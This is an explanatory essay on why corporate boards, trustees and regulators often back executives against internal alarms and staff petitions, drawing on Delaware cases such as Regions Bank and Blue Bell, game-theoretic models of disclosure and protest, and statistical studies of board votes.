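# Why Oversight Bodies Side with Executives against Internal Dissent

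## What oversight bodies do when staff object

Most large organisations put some group of people above their executives. A company has a board of directors, a charity or university has trustees, and a firm in a dangerous or heavily regulated trade also answers to a government regulator. "Oversight body" here means any group with authority to check the people who run an organisation, including all of these and board committees. "Internal dissent" means objection by staff to a decision or practice of their own organisation. Staff may raise an alarm, reporting that something specific is dangerous, unlawful or contrary to the organisation's commitments, or they may submit a staff petition, a signed collective request. In October 2026, for example, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the AI company's Safety and Security Committee about their own dismissal.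 Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI attributes the dismissal to mishandling of sensitive information.

Staff who take an objection to an oversight body often come away believing that it simply sided with the executives. Some of them were wrong about the issue they raised, so their disappointment alone is weak evidence of bias.

### Who the overseers depend on

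Arrangements differ by country and by charter, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| | Who appoints them | Who pays them | Who informs them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Shareholders, usually from a list the board proposes | The company, at rates the board sets | Mainly the executives | Shareholders |
| Trustees of non-profits and universities | Sitting trustees, members, alumni or a state governor | Often nobody; many serve unpaid | Mainly the president or director and their staff | Fellow trustees, or whoever appointed them |
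| Regulators | Elected politicians | Taxpayers, or the regulated firms through fees | The regulated firms, plus the regulator's own inspectors | Elected politicians, sometimes only for cause |

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its rules serve as the common reference. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and holders of a majority of shares can normally remove any director without giving a reason. The board hires and fires the executive officers. Shareholders therefore have formal authority over directors, and directors over executives, while employees have none over either.

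Outside directors typically have other jobs and learn about the company from papers that its officers prepare. The same section of the code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on officers' reports. There is a practical case for this reliance, since a part-time board that had to check every figure could decide very little. But it also means that a board judging a complaint about executives usually starts from the executives' own account.

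### How an alarm travels

*Brewer v. Turner*, a Delaware case, traces one internal warning most of the way up the hierarchy at Regions, a bank based in Alabama. McCormick (2025) was deciding only whether a shareholder's suit over the bank's overdraft fees could go ahead, so the account below consists of allegations and company documents, except where a regulator made a finding.

Regions Bank approved a customer's purchase while the account held enough money, then settled transactions in batches sorted by type. If other debits drained the account in the meantime, the bank charged an overdraft fee when the purchase posted. Jeffrey Lee, the bank's deputy general counsel, said he had tried as early as March 2019 to persuade Regions to stop.

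Staff normally report a concern first to a manager, who can reject it or fail to pass it on. The manager can also respond to a report about a practice by judging the person who made it. Lee alleged that the chief executive, John Turner, saw him as someone who created problems.

Concerns usually go next to a legal or compliance office, or to an internal group assigned to review them. Lee already worked in the legal office, so he raised his concern from the place where most employees would send theirs. Regions had a Customer Transparency Working Group reviewing its overdraft practices, but according to Lee, the group had no power to stop them. When executives refer a concern to people who can only study it, they delay a decision without having to reject the concern.

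The next oversight body is the board committee, and executives write the papers it receives. The materials for a joint meeting of two Regions committees in October 2019 included a draft presentation of more than fifty pages. A bullet point on page four noted that a "customer transparency initiative" would change posting order, and that the bank would have to manage and communicate the changes well. This presented a question about whether the bank was charging people illegally as a matter of change management. The rest of the presentation was blacked out in the shareholder's copy and may have been more candid. But the directors had been discussing overdrafts since February, after a regulator's order against another bank, and at the October meeting the chief risk officer spoke of potential noncompliance. The committees resolved to change the posting method.

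The board received Lee's own account in November 2019, after he had lost his job, in a draft legal complaint alleging that Regions had fired him for raising the matter. Regions settled with him confidentially on November 15, and Turner told the board in a memo four days later. A law firm, Buckley, reviewed the practice and sent its conclusions to the Audit Committee on December 27. McCormick's opinion credits the board with hiring Buckley in one passage and the company in another, which matters because whoever hires investigators usually decides what they examine.

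The fees continued until July 2021, about twenty months after the draft complaint arrived. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2022 that Regions could have stopped sooner but had kept charging the fees while it looked for revenue to replace them. The bank paid $191 million, including about $141 million to customers. Judging by this record, the committees had accepted that a change was needed before Lee's complaint reached them, and the harm came from the delay in making it.

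Products from Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, described a complaint alleging that management received food safety warnings but the board received no equivalent report. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, management sent the board reports on general operations and decided whether they would mention food safety. On those facts, nobody needed to suppress the warnings, because they reached the board only if management chose to include them.

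### What counts as siding with executives

An outsider can observe four outcomes that might deserve the description:

- the overseer opens no inquiry;
- the overseer leaves the inquiry to management;
- the overseer upholds the executive after an independent inquiry;
- the overseer punishes the dissenter, or lets the executives do so.

One case can show several of these, and they differ a good deal as evidence of bias.

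The weakest evidence of bias toward executives comes from cases where an oversight body upholds the executive after an independent inquiry. A fair overseer would do the same whenever the executive was right, so the number of such cases means little without knowing how often executives are right.

An overseer's failure to investigate a complaint can count as siding with executives only if the overseer had received the complaint and had good reason to look into it. No board can investigate everything, and a vague complaint, or one the board has already answered, may deserve nothing further. A specific report of serious danger does warrant an inquiry, because the board cannot otherwise know whether the executives are right. On the facts alleged, Blue Bell's directors never received the contamination findings. Their failure to investigate may be a grave failure of oversight, but it doesn't show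 that they sided with executives.

Management routinely runs its own inquiries, which is sensible for something like a disputed expense claim in a branch office. But an inquiry is suspect, whatever it concludes, when the executives running it are the people staff complained about.

Retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern, is the most telling of the four when it can be proved. People who raise concerns honestly are sometimes wrong, but that does not justify firing them. The reason for a punishment is hard to prove because the employer will nearly always offer another one, and sometimes it will be true. Lee's case involved more than retaliation from the start. Regions had passed him over for general counsel in favour of a woman, and his draft complaint accused the bank of sex discrimination as well as of firing him over the fees.

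### Three explanations and a rival

One reason an overseer may back executives more often than the facts warrant is capture, meaning that it depends on the people it oversees through appointment, money, career prospects, friendship or a shared outlook. In the Blue Bell case, the shareholder could sue without first asking the board to do so only by showing reason to doubt the impartiality of eight directors. The lower court had counted seven, so the dispute came down to W.J. Rankin. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981 and promoted him to chief financial officer five years later, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. Strine held that such ties gave reason to doubt that Rankin could judge the chief executive impartially. The lower court had a reasonable basis for disagreeing, since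 Rankin had once supported splitting the roles of chair and chief executive against the chief executive's wishes, as Atkins and Lockwood recount in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. But a director who owes someone his career may still oppose him occasionally, so that vote did not rule out dependence.

Information asymmetry might lead a board to side with management even if its members were complete strangers to the chief executive. Executives know more than the overseer and control much of what it sees, so the board may have heard little besides management's account.

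The remaining explanation is reputational commitment, an overseer's stake in its own past choices. A board that appointed a chief executive, praised her and defended her last year has to admit its own error to find against her. Delaware courts recognise a similar problem, that people are poor judges of complaints about their own conduct. They do not require a shareholder to ask directors to bring a lawsuit when most of those directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability in it. In those cases the directors have money at stake as well as pride.

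A simpler possible explanation than these three is that the executives are usually right. They have more information and often more experience, and they must weigh drawbacks that a single employee may never see. Many complaints rest on a misunderstanding, and some serve the complainant's own interests. But a complainant with a personal motive can be right. Lee had a personal grievance, and the regulator still found that the fees broke the law.

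A single case rarely shows which of these explanations is right, but many cases might. If capture is the main cause, overseers without ties to the executives should back them less often. If the cause is a lack of independent information, the same overseers should decide differently once they have facts from someone who does not depend on management. If the cause is reputational commitment, directors who had no part in hiring the chief executive should be more willing to hear a case against her. If executives are usually right, independent checks should usually clear them.

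### Which cases anyone hears about

The best-documented cases of ignored dissent come from disasters. When an aircraft crashes, as two Boeing 737 MAX jets did in 2018 and 2019, investigators with legal powers go through the files and find the engineers who objected. When a board rightly dismisses an objection, no disaster follows, so nobody investigates and the objection stays in the files.

Readers who take inquiry reports one at a time can't tell a careful board from a negligent one. Suppose that two boards each receive 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are correct. The careful board acts on 90 of the correct alarms and the negligent board on only 10, while both reject 850 of the 900 mistaken alarms. If every correct alarm that a board rejects leads to a disaster and an inquiry, the careful board has 10 disasters and the negligent board has 90. In every case, the inquiry finds that the board rejected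 a correct warning.

Being usually right to say no is also a weak defence for overseers. In the same example, about 99% of the careful board's rejections were right, but so were about 90% of the negligent board's, because most of the alarms were mistaken. The boards differ in the share of correct alarms they acted on. Measuring that share requires knowing which alarms somebody heeded, and those leave almost as little trace as the ones a board rightly dismissed.

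AmSouth, another Alabama bank, paid $50 million in fines in 2004, mainly because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions, including some connected with a fraud that at least one employee had suspected in 2000. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee the bank, but Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, rejected their case, writing that they were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith". He cited a consultant's report that described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, yearly presentations to the board and quarterly review by a committee. A federal agency had found, though, that the bank's programme lacked adequate oversight by board and management.

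Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides some cases in which employees were right. Lee's settlement was confidential, and the documents in his case surfaced because a shareholder obtained some 20,000 pages of company records. Other employees whose warnings were correct will have settled and kept quiet without any shareholder obtaining the records.

### What US company law asks of directors

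The business judgment rule limits what a director risks by backing an executive. Judges presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, a wording that later courts quote from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). (The court overruled *Aronson* on other grounds in 2000.) The shareholder in that case challenged a generous contract for a 75-year-old director who owned 47% of the company and who, the shareholder alleged, had personally picked the whole board. The court held that the shareholder had not pleaded enough specific facts to sue without first asking the directors to act.

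Judges examine how the board reached its decision. *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, says that even a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" creates no liability if the directors reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests. The court reasoned that second-guessing by ill-equipped judges and juries would hurt investors in the long run. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* adds that judges usually step in over carelessness only when it amounts to gross negligence, and that a company's charter can spare directors from paying damages even then. A board that hears an employee's warning, informs itself and backs the chief executive is therefore safe from liability, even if the employee turns out to have been right.

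The *Caremark* case also gave its name to a duty that covers inaction. Under a 1963 judgment, directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up a "corporate system of espionage". The *Caremark* court read this narrowly and held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists and brings them the information they need. In *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, they must have known that they were neglecting their duty. A breach counts as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot exempt them from paying damages.

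Claims of this kind seldom succeed. The AmSouth shareholders lost after conceding that no "red flags", or warnings of illegality, had reached the directors. Directors who install a channel and hear nothing through it are therefore fairly safe, which gives boards an awkward incentive. *Marchand* narrowed this protection somewhat. Blue Bell made only ice cream, yet its board allegedly had no food-safety committee and no arrangement for hearing about contamination. Strine required only that the board at least "try". *Brewer* concerned a board that did receive a warning, Lee's draft complaint. The law firm Sidley's *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* (2025) draws the lesson that hiring outside lawyers to investigate, without timely correction, does not automatically rebut an inference of bad faith. *Marchand* and *Brewer* each allowed a suit to proceed, but neither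 found that the directors had done wrong.

These rules help the employee who raised the alarm only indirectly, because shareholders bring the suits on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The duty also applies mainly to breaches of law. If an employee warns that a lawful product is too dangerous to sell, the decision is a business judgment, and directors who carefully consider the warning and reject it have usually done all that Delaware law requires.

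## Models of why an overseer may discount dissent

An oversight body sometimes has good reason to discount an alarm, as this example shows. Suppose that 5% of the firms in a trade sell a product with a serious fault. Staff raise an alarm in 60% of the faulty firms and in 10% of the sound ones, since people misread data and some hold grudges. When the board asks the executives, they deny the fault in 90% of the sound firms and in 70% of the faulty ones, where they may be lying or unaware of it. The board can also pay for verification, a check by someone who does not depend on those executives. The check finds 80% of real faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of sound firms. The table applies these rates to 4,000 firms. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that each source makes its mistakes independently of the others.

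| What the board has learned | Faulty firms | Sound firms | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| An alarm | 120 | 380 | 24% |
| An alarm, then a denial | 84 | 342 | 20% |
| An alarm, then a positive check | 96 | 19 | 83% |
| An alarm, then a negative check | 24 | 361 | 6% |

A board that does nothing after hearing only the alarm will be right about three times in four, whether or not it is captured. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, evidence counts according to how much more likely it is when the fault exists than when it doesn't. An alarm is six times as likely when the fault exists, and a positive check is sixteen times as likely. A denial is only 22% less likely, because executives deny real faults nearly as often as imaginary ones, so it barely changes the probability of a fault.

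If executives denied just 20% of real faults, a denial would lower the chance that a fault is real to below 7%, and the board would be right to believe them. A board can learn how often its executives deny real faults only by checking some of their denials.

### From probability to action

A board can be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. Suppose a recall costs the firm $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if the product is faulty. The recall is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, so the board should order it at 24%, and still at 20% after the executives' denial. In general, the board should act when p > C/L, where p is the chance of a fault, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent if there is a fault.

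A director who finds against a chief executive can also lose a friend, lose her seat or reveal that she helped appoint the wrong person. If she weighs these consequences as heavily as a loss of K to the firm, her threshold rises to (C + K)/L. With K at $15 million, the threshold is 25%, just above the alarm's 24%. A director who owns 1% of the firm bears only $1 million of the loss and $100,000 of the recall's cost, so a private cost of $150,000 is enough to raise her threshold to 25%.

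Verification leaves less room for this. A director with either threshold would vote for the recall at 83% but not at 6%. A self-interested director may still prefer not to order the check. Knowing more can't hurt her if nobody else ever learns what she knew, but Delaware judges look for warnings that reached the directors, and a written finding is one.

Capture and reputational commitment both raise K, while information asymmetry affects p.

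### What executives choose to report

Executives' reports to a board are often close to what economists call cheap talk, in which the speaker faces no penalty for a misleading statement and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that if such a speaker is better informed than the listener and wants something slightly different, the speaker will disclose only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

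In a simple model, the seriousness of a safety problem is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The board wants a response that matches the problem, and the chief executive wants one 10 points weaker. If the board believed exact figures, he would understate each by 10. The board would learn to add 10 back, and he would have to understate by more, so exact figures would soon carry no information. A coarse report can still be informative. He reports "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above it, and the board responds at the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. With a problem of exactly 70, he would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so he gains nothing by switching labels. A problem of 65 gets a response of 35, even though the report was truthful.

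The ranges widen as interests diverge. The executive can use seven ranges when he and the board want responses 1 point apart, but only one when they want responses 25 points apart. With only one range, the board learns nothing by asking him.

The same reasoning applies to staff. If the board knows that a safety engineer wants stronger measures than it does, it will discount her reports too, and it may do so without favouring management. But it should not discount her reports while taking the chief executive at his word, because he also has a stake.

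These results depend on the board's inability to check what it is told. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach dating from work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Under that approach, an executive with good test results will show them, so the board can assume that missing results are bad. This only works if the directors know that the tests exist. Blue Bell's directors, who allegedly never saw the listeria findings, would have had to know about the tests to ask for the results.

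*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) gives a reason why a stricter board may get less information from a chief executive. In their model, the board both advises and monitors him. He likes advice, which improves when he shares what he knows, but he dislikes monitoring, because a well-informed board is more likely to take the decision away from him. They cite the governance writer Joseph Bower's view that formally overruling a chief executive "is tantamount to firing" him.

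In the model, the board chooses the probability π that it takes control of a decision. Independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and g is the gap between the project the chief executive prefers and the one that is best for shareholders. The board sets π = I·g² if he has told it nothing and π = I·(g² + σ²) if he has informed it, where σ² is the uncertainty he would still have after its advice. Sharing information therefore raises his risk of losing control by I·σ². That extra risk grows with the board's independence, while the benefit of good advice stays the same. He tells the board everything until its independence reaches a certain level, then nothing above that level. The level is lower the more he values control.

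Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendly board than a strict one, because executives will tell it more. Adams and Ferreira find that the dilemma disappears when separate bodies advise and monitor, as in European countries with a supervisory board, and they suggest that an audit committee partly serves the same purpose. The theory suits executives' interests, and it is hard to test because researchers rarely see what managers withhold. It would be wrong if executives told strict boards as much as friendly ones.

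The model also assumes that the board relies mainly on the chief executive for facts about the firm. If directors often learn the same things elsewhere, his silence does less harm, and shareholders can choose a stricter board. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, doubted that a board could detect wrongdoing by managers directly, and expected it to rely on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the news media. Their list omits employees, who are often the first to know. A working channel from staff to directors would give a strict board some of the information that its strictness discourages executives from sharing.

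### Why firms stop staff from going over a manager's head

Many firms discourage employees from going directly to top managers and expect them to follow the chain of command, starting with their own manager. The usual explanation is that top managers would otherwise get too many messages. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) instead attributes the practice to the risk that managers who feel threatened by their subordinates will hire less capable ones.

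The model has a principal at the top, a manager and a worker. The manager recruits and trains the worker, and the principal sees only how well the unit performs. A worker who is better than her manager can try to prove it to the principal and take his job. She gets through to the principal with probability φ, which measures how open the firm is. Only a poor manager faces a dilemma, because a good worker helps him keep his job by improving the unit's results but may also expose him.

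Suppose a poor manager's unit succeeds 40% of the time with a good worker and 20% of the time with a poor one. Once a message has more than a 50% chance of reaching the top, he will seek out a poor worker. The firm then gets poor workers and no messages, because a poor worker has nothing to report that would win her the job. A completely closed channel is more profitable than a completely open one if the principal has no say over the manager's hiring, gives no more weight to the future than to the present, and gains nothing else from openness.

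Letting workers bypass their manager is more beneficial when top management has real control over hiring, when the manager's job is worth little more than the worker's, or when severance pay reduces the manager's loss from being replaced. Friebel and Raith cite a survey in which only 9% of 305 firms had staff appraise their managers, and management writers who warn that managers resent employees who bypass them. Neither rules out the overload explanation. A better test would compare jobs, because their theory implies stricter rules against bypassing managers where subordinates are qualified to replace their boss. Equally strict rules everywhere would count against the theory.

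The model has limits as an account of safety alarms. Its worker wants her manager's job and can prove that she deserves it, whereas an employee who reports listeria in an ice cream plant may only want a clean plant. That report can still embarrass the manager, so he has some reason to fear it. But the argument supports restricting staff who report that their boss is incompetent much better than it supports restricting staff who report a hazard. A firm could keep the chain of command for complaints about a boss's competence and open a direct line for hazard reports, as long as hazard reports did not routinely decide who gets promoted.

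### How much a signature adds

Staff who can't get an alarm past their managers may try to gather more supporters. In the opening example, reports from two employees who each found the fault independently would raise the estimated chance of a fault from 5% to 65%, and reports from three would raise it to 92%. Suppose instead that one engineer writes a memo and 300 colleagues, who have seen no fault themselves, sign a petition based on it. If they would have signed whether or not the memo was right, the petition adds no evidence, and the chance of a fault stays at 24%, as it was after the memo alone. The signatures add some evidence if colleagues checked the memo for errors or know its author to be careful, but people who rely on the same memo will share its mistakes.

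A board also has to consider who is dissenting. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, studied a political leader who judges a policy by the size of the protest against it. Protesting is a burden, and people differ in how much they care and in what they know. Some extremists protest whatever they know, to sway the leader. Protest is informative only when it comes from moderates who would have stayed at home if they had seen nothing wrong. The leader therefore subtracts the extremists from the turnout and changes the policy if enough moderates remain.

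By the same logic, a board that expects 80 employees to sign any petition against the chief executive should treat 100 signatures as 20. This is sensible as long as the 80 is an honest estimate, but a defensive board can easily set it too high. The leader in Lohmann's model also doesn't hear from some informed people, who stay silent because they would benefit from an uninformed decision or because they care little about the outcome. A small number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that all is well. Lohmann's account would be wrong if leaders reacted to the raw count regardless of who had turned out.

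*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini 2017) shows that even a large group of well-meaning moderates may convey no information. Suppose staff want a product withdrawn if a fault is more likely than not, while the board wants 90% certainty. Each employee has examined the product independently, and each one's impression is right 60% of the time. An employee who saw nothing wrong considers whether to sign a petition for withdrawal anyway. Her signature matters only if it brings the board to 90%, which requires that many colleagues saw a fault. The board would count her as another who did. She knows she didn't, but correcting for this lowers the probability of a fault only to 80%, far above the 50% she requires. She therefore signs, and because her colleagues would reason the same way, the signatures give the board no information.

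Everyone else reasons the same way and signs regardless of what they saw, so the board has no reason to heed the signatures. Better evidence would help, though more signatures would not. If each impression were right 80% of the time, the same correction would bring the chance down to 36%, and an employee who had seen nothing wrong would refuse to sign. A smaller gap between the board's standards and the staff's also helps.

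The problem arises because the board has not committed in advance to how it will respond. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, point out that if a decision maker could commit to changing policy at a given turnout, a protest would work like an election and the protesters' information would generally reach the decision maker. They also show that people can overcome the problem by sharing information before deciding whether to protest. If 25 employees pool separate impressions that are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, and a group with evidence that good will decline to sign a complaint when the evidence is against it. Sharing therefore helps when colleagues bring different observations rather than repeating the same one.

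Real people probably don't reason so precisely about the one signature that would change the decision, and in these authors' own experiments participants revealed more of what they knew than the theory predicted. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, objected on other grounds. They added a cost of taking part that varies by person, and some activists who turn out whatever the facts. The cost makes a protest more believable, since people who could have avoided it by staying home came because of what they knew. Whether a protest can inform the decision maker then depends on his "burden of proof", the least evidence that would change his mind, and no longer on how far his preferences differ from the protesters'. Fear of retaliation would also make each signature more credible, but it would silence people who know something and can't take the risk.

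Under either model, a fair-minded board can ignore a long petition. Staff would inform it better by attaching three independent sets of observations than by collecting another 300 names.

### Chief executives who help choose their overseers

Most of the models so far assume that the board has honest aims. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) explains how directors whom a chief executive helped select can still monitor him effectively, and also how a board loses its independence. In the model, when a seat falls vacant, the chief executive and the existing directors bargain, openly or tacitly, over who will fill it. His bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with possible replacements.

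A new chief executive has no record with the firm and little bargaining power. After several good years, the directors would hate to lose him, and he can use that to get more agreeable directors appointed as seats fall vacant. By his tenth year, he may answer to a board that he largely shaped, and any alarm from staff goes to that board.

*CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) finds the pattern that bargaining implies in data from 1920 to 2011. Board independence rises when the chief executive changes, then falls over the new chief executive's tenure, and it falls faster if the firm has done well. If boards had lost independence just as fast under failing chief executives, friendship or length of service would be a better explanation than bargaining. A rule that kept the chief executive out of director nominations altogether would remove this mechanism.

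Capture of this kind is hard to distinguish from the possibility that executives are usually right, because it develops from the executive having been right. Directors trust him because of his past performance, and that trust makes them less inclined to examine an alarm about something happening now. Adams and colleagues caution against condemning a board just because it is friendly. People choose governance arrangements in response to the problems they face, so a board that looks weak may be the best the firm could get. Showing that a board's friendliness did harm requires evidence about its decisions as well as its membership.

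### Standing by an earlier choice

A director with no ties to the chief executive may still have voted to appoint him. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989), explained why someone might knowingly persist with a bad choice to protect their reputation. In their model, a manager picks a project and later learns privately whether it is going wrong. Talented managers are more likely to pick well, so changing course suggests that a manager is less talented.

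Suppose that half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers pick the right project 90% of the time and the rest 60% of the time. If every manager responded honestly to bad news, observers would give one who stuck with his project a 60% chance of being talented, and one who abandoned it a 20% chance. A manager whose career depends on that opinion has a strong reason to carry on. He persists because changing course would reveal what he has privately learned, not because of the money already spent.

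The original model concerns a manager and a project, but it can be extended to a board that hired a chief executive and then receives damaging evidence about her from staff. Dismissing her would show everyone that the board chose badly, whereas keeping her might hide the mistake. Most organisations prefer staff to raise alarms in confidential reports to the board, which gives the board this incentive to keep her. The incentive disappears once outsiders have seen the same evidence, because keeping her no longer conceals anything. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, reported experiments in which private information played a key role in determining when people persisted. If boards were just as likely to keep failing executives after the evidence became public, there would have to be a different cause, perhaps a need to justify themselves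 in their own eyes.

Dissenters who make an alarm public remove one reason for the board to ignore it, but they also make admitting fault harder, since more people are watching. Which effect is larger depends on how much the public can already see.

Boards decide as groups, and concern for reputation can lead a group to hide its disagreements. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) model a committee whose members want to make a good decision and to seem well informed. The members pool what they know before voting. Because well-informed people tend to see the same truth, open disagreement suggests that at least one member is poorly informed, so the members show a united front once they have decided. Visser and Swank also found that concern for reputation does not make the committee cling to the safe, conventional option.

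Their concern for reputation also makes the unconventional decision more attractive, because a committee that defies expectations gives the impression that all its members saw good reason to do so. On most boards, the unconventional decision would be to back the staff against the chief executive. This model alone therefore does not support the claim that overseers side with executives. If anything, it implies that they would favor the staff.

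When a board presents a united front, staff whose case it rejects can't tell whether the vote was 9 to 0 or 5 to 4, and they may drop a case that nearly won. Publishing the minutes may not help. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) argued that committees forced to be transparent will hold their real discussions in meetings beforehand, and they looked for evidence of this in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. If directors routinely had to record and explain dissenting votes, those votes would be evidence against a united front, provided that the directors had not settled the matter in private beforehand.

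### When disagreement improves decisions

A well-run organisation may still want dissent. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) modelled a decision maker who chooses a project and an implementer who carries it out. Each personally prefers one project, and the chosen project succeeds only if the choice is sound and the implementer works at it.

If the decision-maker and the implementer prefer the same project, she can choose it whatever the facts and he will still work hard. If he prefers a different one, he will work hard on hers only if he believes the evidence favours it. Because she needs his effort, she has a reason to follow the evidence, and others who know this can trust her choices more. In a 2005 draft, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar described this as "passive resistance" in the chain of command. The drawback is that an implementer who dislikes the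 project may work less hard on it even when the choice was right.

Dissent is worth the loss of morale when uncertainty is high and information is useful. On a routine job with a known answer, it only lowers morale. It also has no effect if the firm can replace the implementer at once or get the work done without his goodwill. This gives oversight bodies a reason to question their habit of judging an executive by how harmonious her staff are. A chief executive who replaces every sceptic with an enthusiast will have a more motivated firm, but she will lose one of her own reasons for sticking to the evidence.

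The model concerns disagreement about which project to prefer and is less informative about people who use dissent opportunistically. Argyres and Mui address that problem in *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent*. They show that an organisation's rules for argument can change what people stand to gain or lose by speaking up. Balanced rules that require people to give reasons can bring out useful objections while limiting opportunistic ones. Someone has to enforce such rules, though, and a chief executive who is the target of the objection is a poor choice.

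### Exit, voice and leverage

An implementer who withholds effort does more than inform his boss. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline. Members can choose exit, leaving without trying to fix it, or voice, speaking up in the hope of changing it. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit and voice as a bargaining problem. Exit is costly, and the leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. Voice is also costly, but it earns members a share of what the organisation saves by keeping them. Suppose that losing 40 engineers would cost a firm $30 million and adopting the policy they want would cost it $10 million. Adopting the policy to keep them saves $20 million, and the engineers can bargain over how to divide that saving whether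 or not they are right about the policy.

Leverage, the loss that dissenters can impose on an overseer that ignores them, therefore differs from information, and a petition can carry either or both. Information changes p, the board's estimate of the chance of a fault, while leverage lowers the threshold that p must exceed for the board to act, without changing p itself. If the board expects to lose X by ignoring the petition, it will act when p exceeds (C + K − X)/L. For the reluctant board in the recall example, C is $10 million, K is $15 million and L is $100 million. An X of $5 million lowers its threshold from 25% to 20%, which is low enough for the original alarm to succeed. If X is above $25 million, the board will order the recall even if it is certain that the product is safe.

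Staff leverage can offset a board's bias, but it can also push a fair board into a mistake. Staff sometimes use it to support an executive. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed.

In practice, dissent can carry both information and leverage. An engineer who would give up her salary over a fault presumably believes the fault exists, so her threat to resign is evidence as well as pressure, though it is weaker evidence if a rival has already offered her a better job. An observer can still partly separate the two by looking at which dissenters the board listens to. A board that responds to leverage should yield to people who are hard to replace, whether or not they know anything about the matter, and should lose interest once they have no other job to go to. If the board responds to information, a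 junior technician with the original test results should influence it more than a famous scientist who has only read the memo.

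## Statistical studies of boards and trustees

Formal models give reasons why boards might favour their executives, but only data can show how often they do. Companies don't publish the complaints that reach their boards, so most researchers have studied votes, dismissals, pay and detected fraud. These studies show how boards treat chief executives in general, and only indirectly how they treat staff who object. They are still useful, because a board that keeps a chief executive despite plainly poor results will probably not be tougher when the bad news comes from one employee.

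### How often boards say no

Researchers almost never see what happens inside a boardroom. For *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies, each for one year between 2007 and 2009. The Israeli government owned nine outright and about half of each of the other two. Schwartz-Ziv read 4,758 pages covering 402 board and committee meetings and recorded whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal on each decision.

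The boards departed from the proposal in 2.5% of their decisions and rejected it outright in 0.9%. The two kinds of refusal together made up 1% of decisions on business matters and 4.5% of those on personnel and benefits. Management gave directors only one option 99% of the time. Directors still asked for more information on 8% of the items and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted differently from what the chief executive wanted.

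An approval rate of 97.5% alone doesn't show bias, because good executives bring good proposals and tend not to bring ones they expect the board to reject. But the minutes contain examples of directors giving way. At two of the companies, the board wanted to cut the annual budget substantially. One board insisted on a new budget. At the other, the chief executive said he considered such interference close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved his original figures. The statistics count that case as agreement. At another company, the chief executive chose the new strategic partner himself and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

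These directors were unusual in that government ministers appointed them, their reappointment did not depend on how the company performed, and they received between $185 and $350 a meeting. They therefore had little money to gain or lose from a confrontation. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that interview studies of large listed companies describe the same reluctance to confront the chief executive. The minutes also leave out conversations between directors and executives outside the meetings, in which a chief executive might learn that a proposal would fail and drop it.

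### When a director dissents

China offers a much larger record, because since 2004 its securities regulator has made listed companies disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, with the director's name and reasons. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every such case up to 2012 and found 859 proposals, at about 0.6% of all board meetings by their estimate. In roughly two-thirds of cases only one independent director objected, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway. The typical board had nine members, of whom three were independent, so the independent directors could not block a proposal alone even if they all opposed it.

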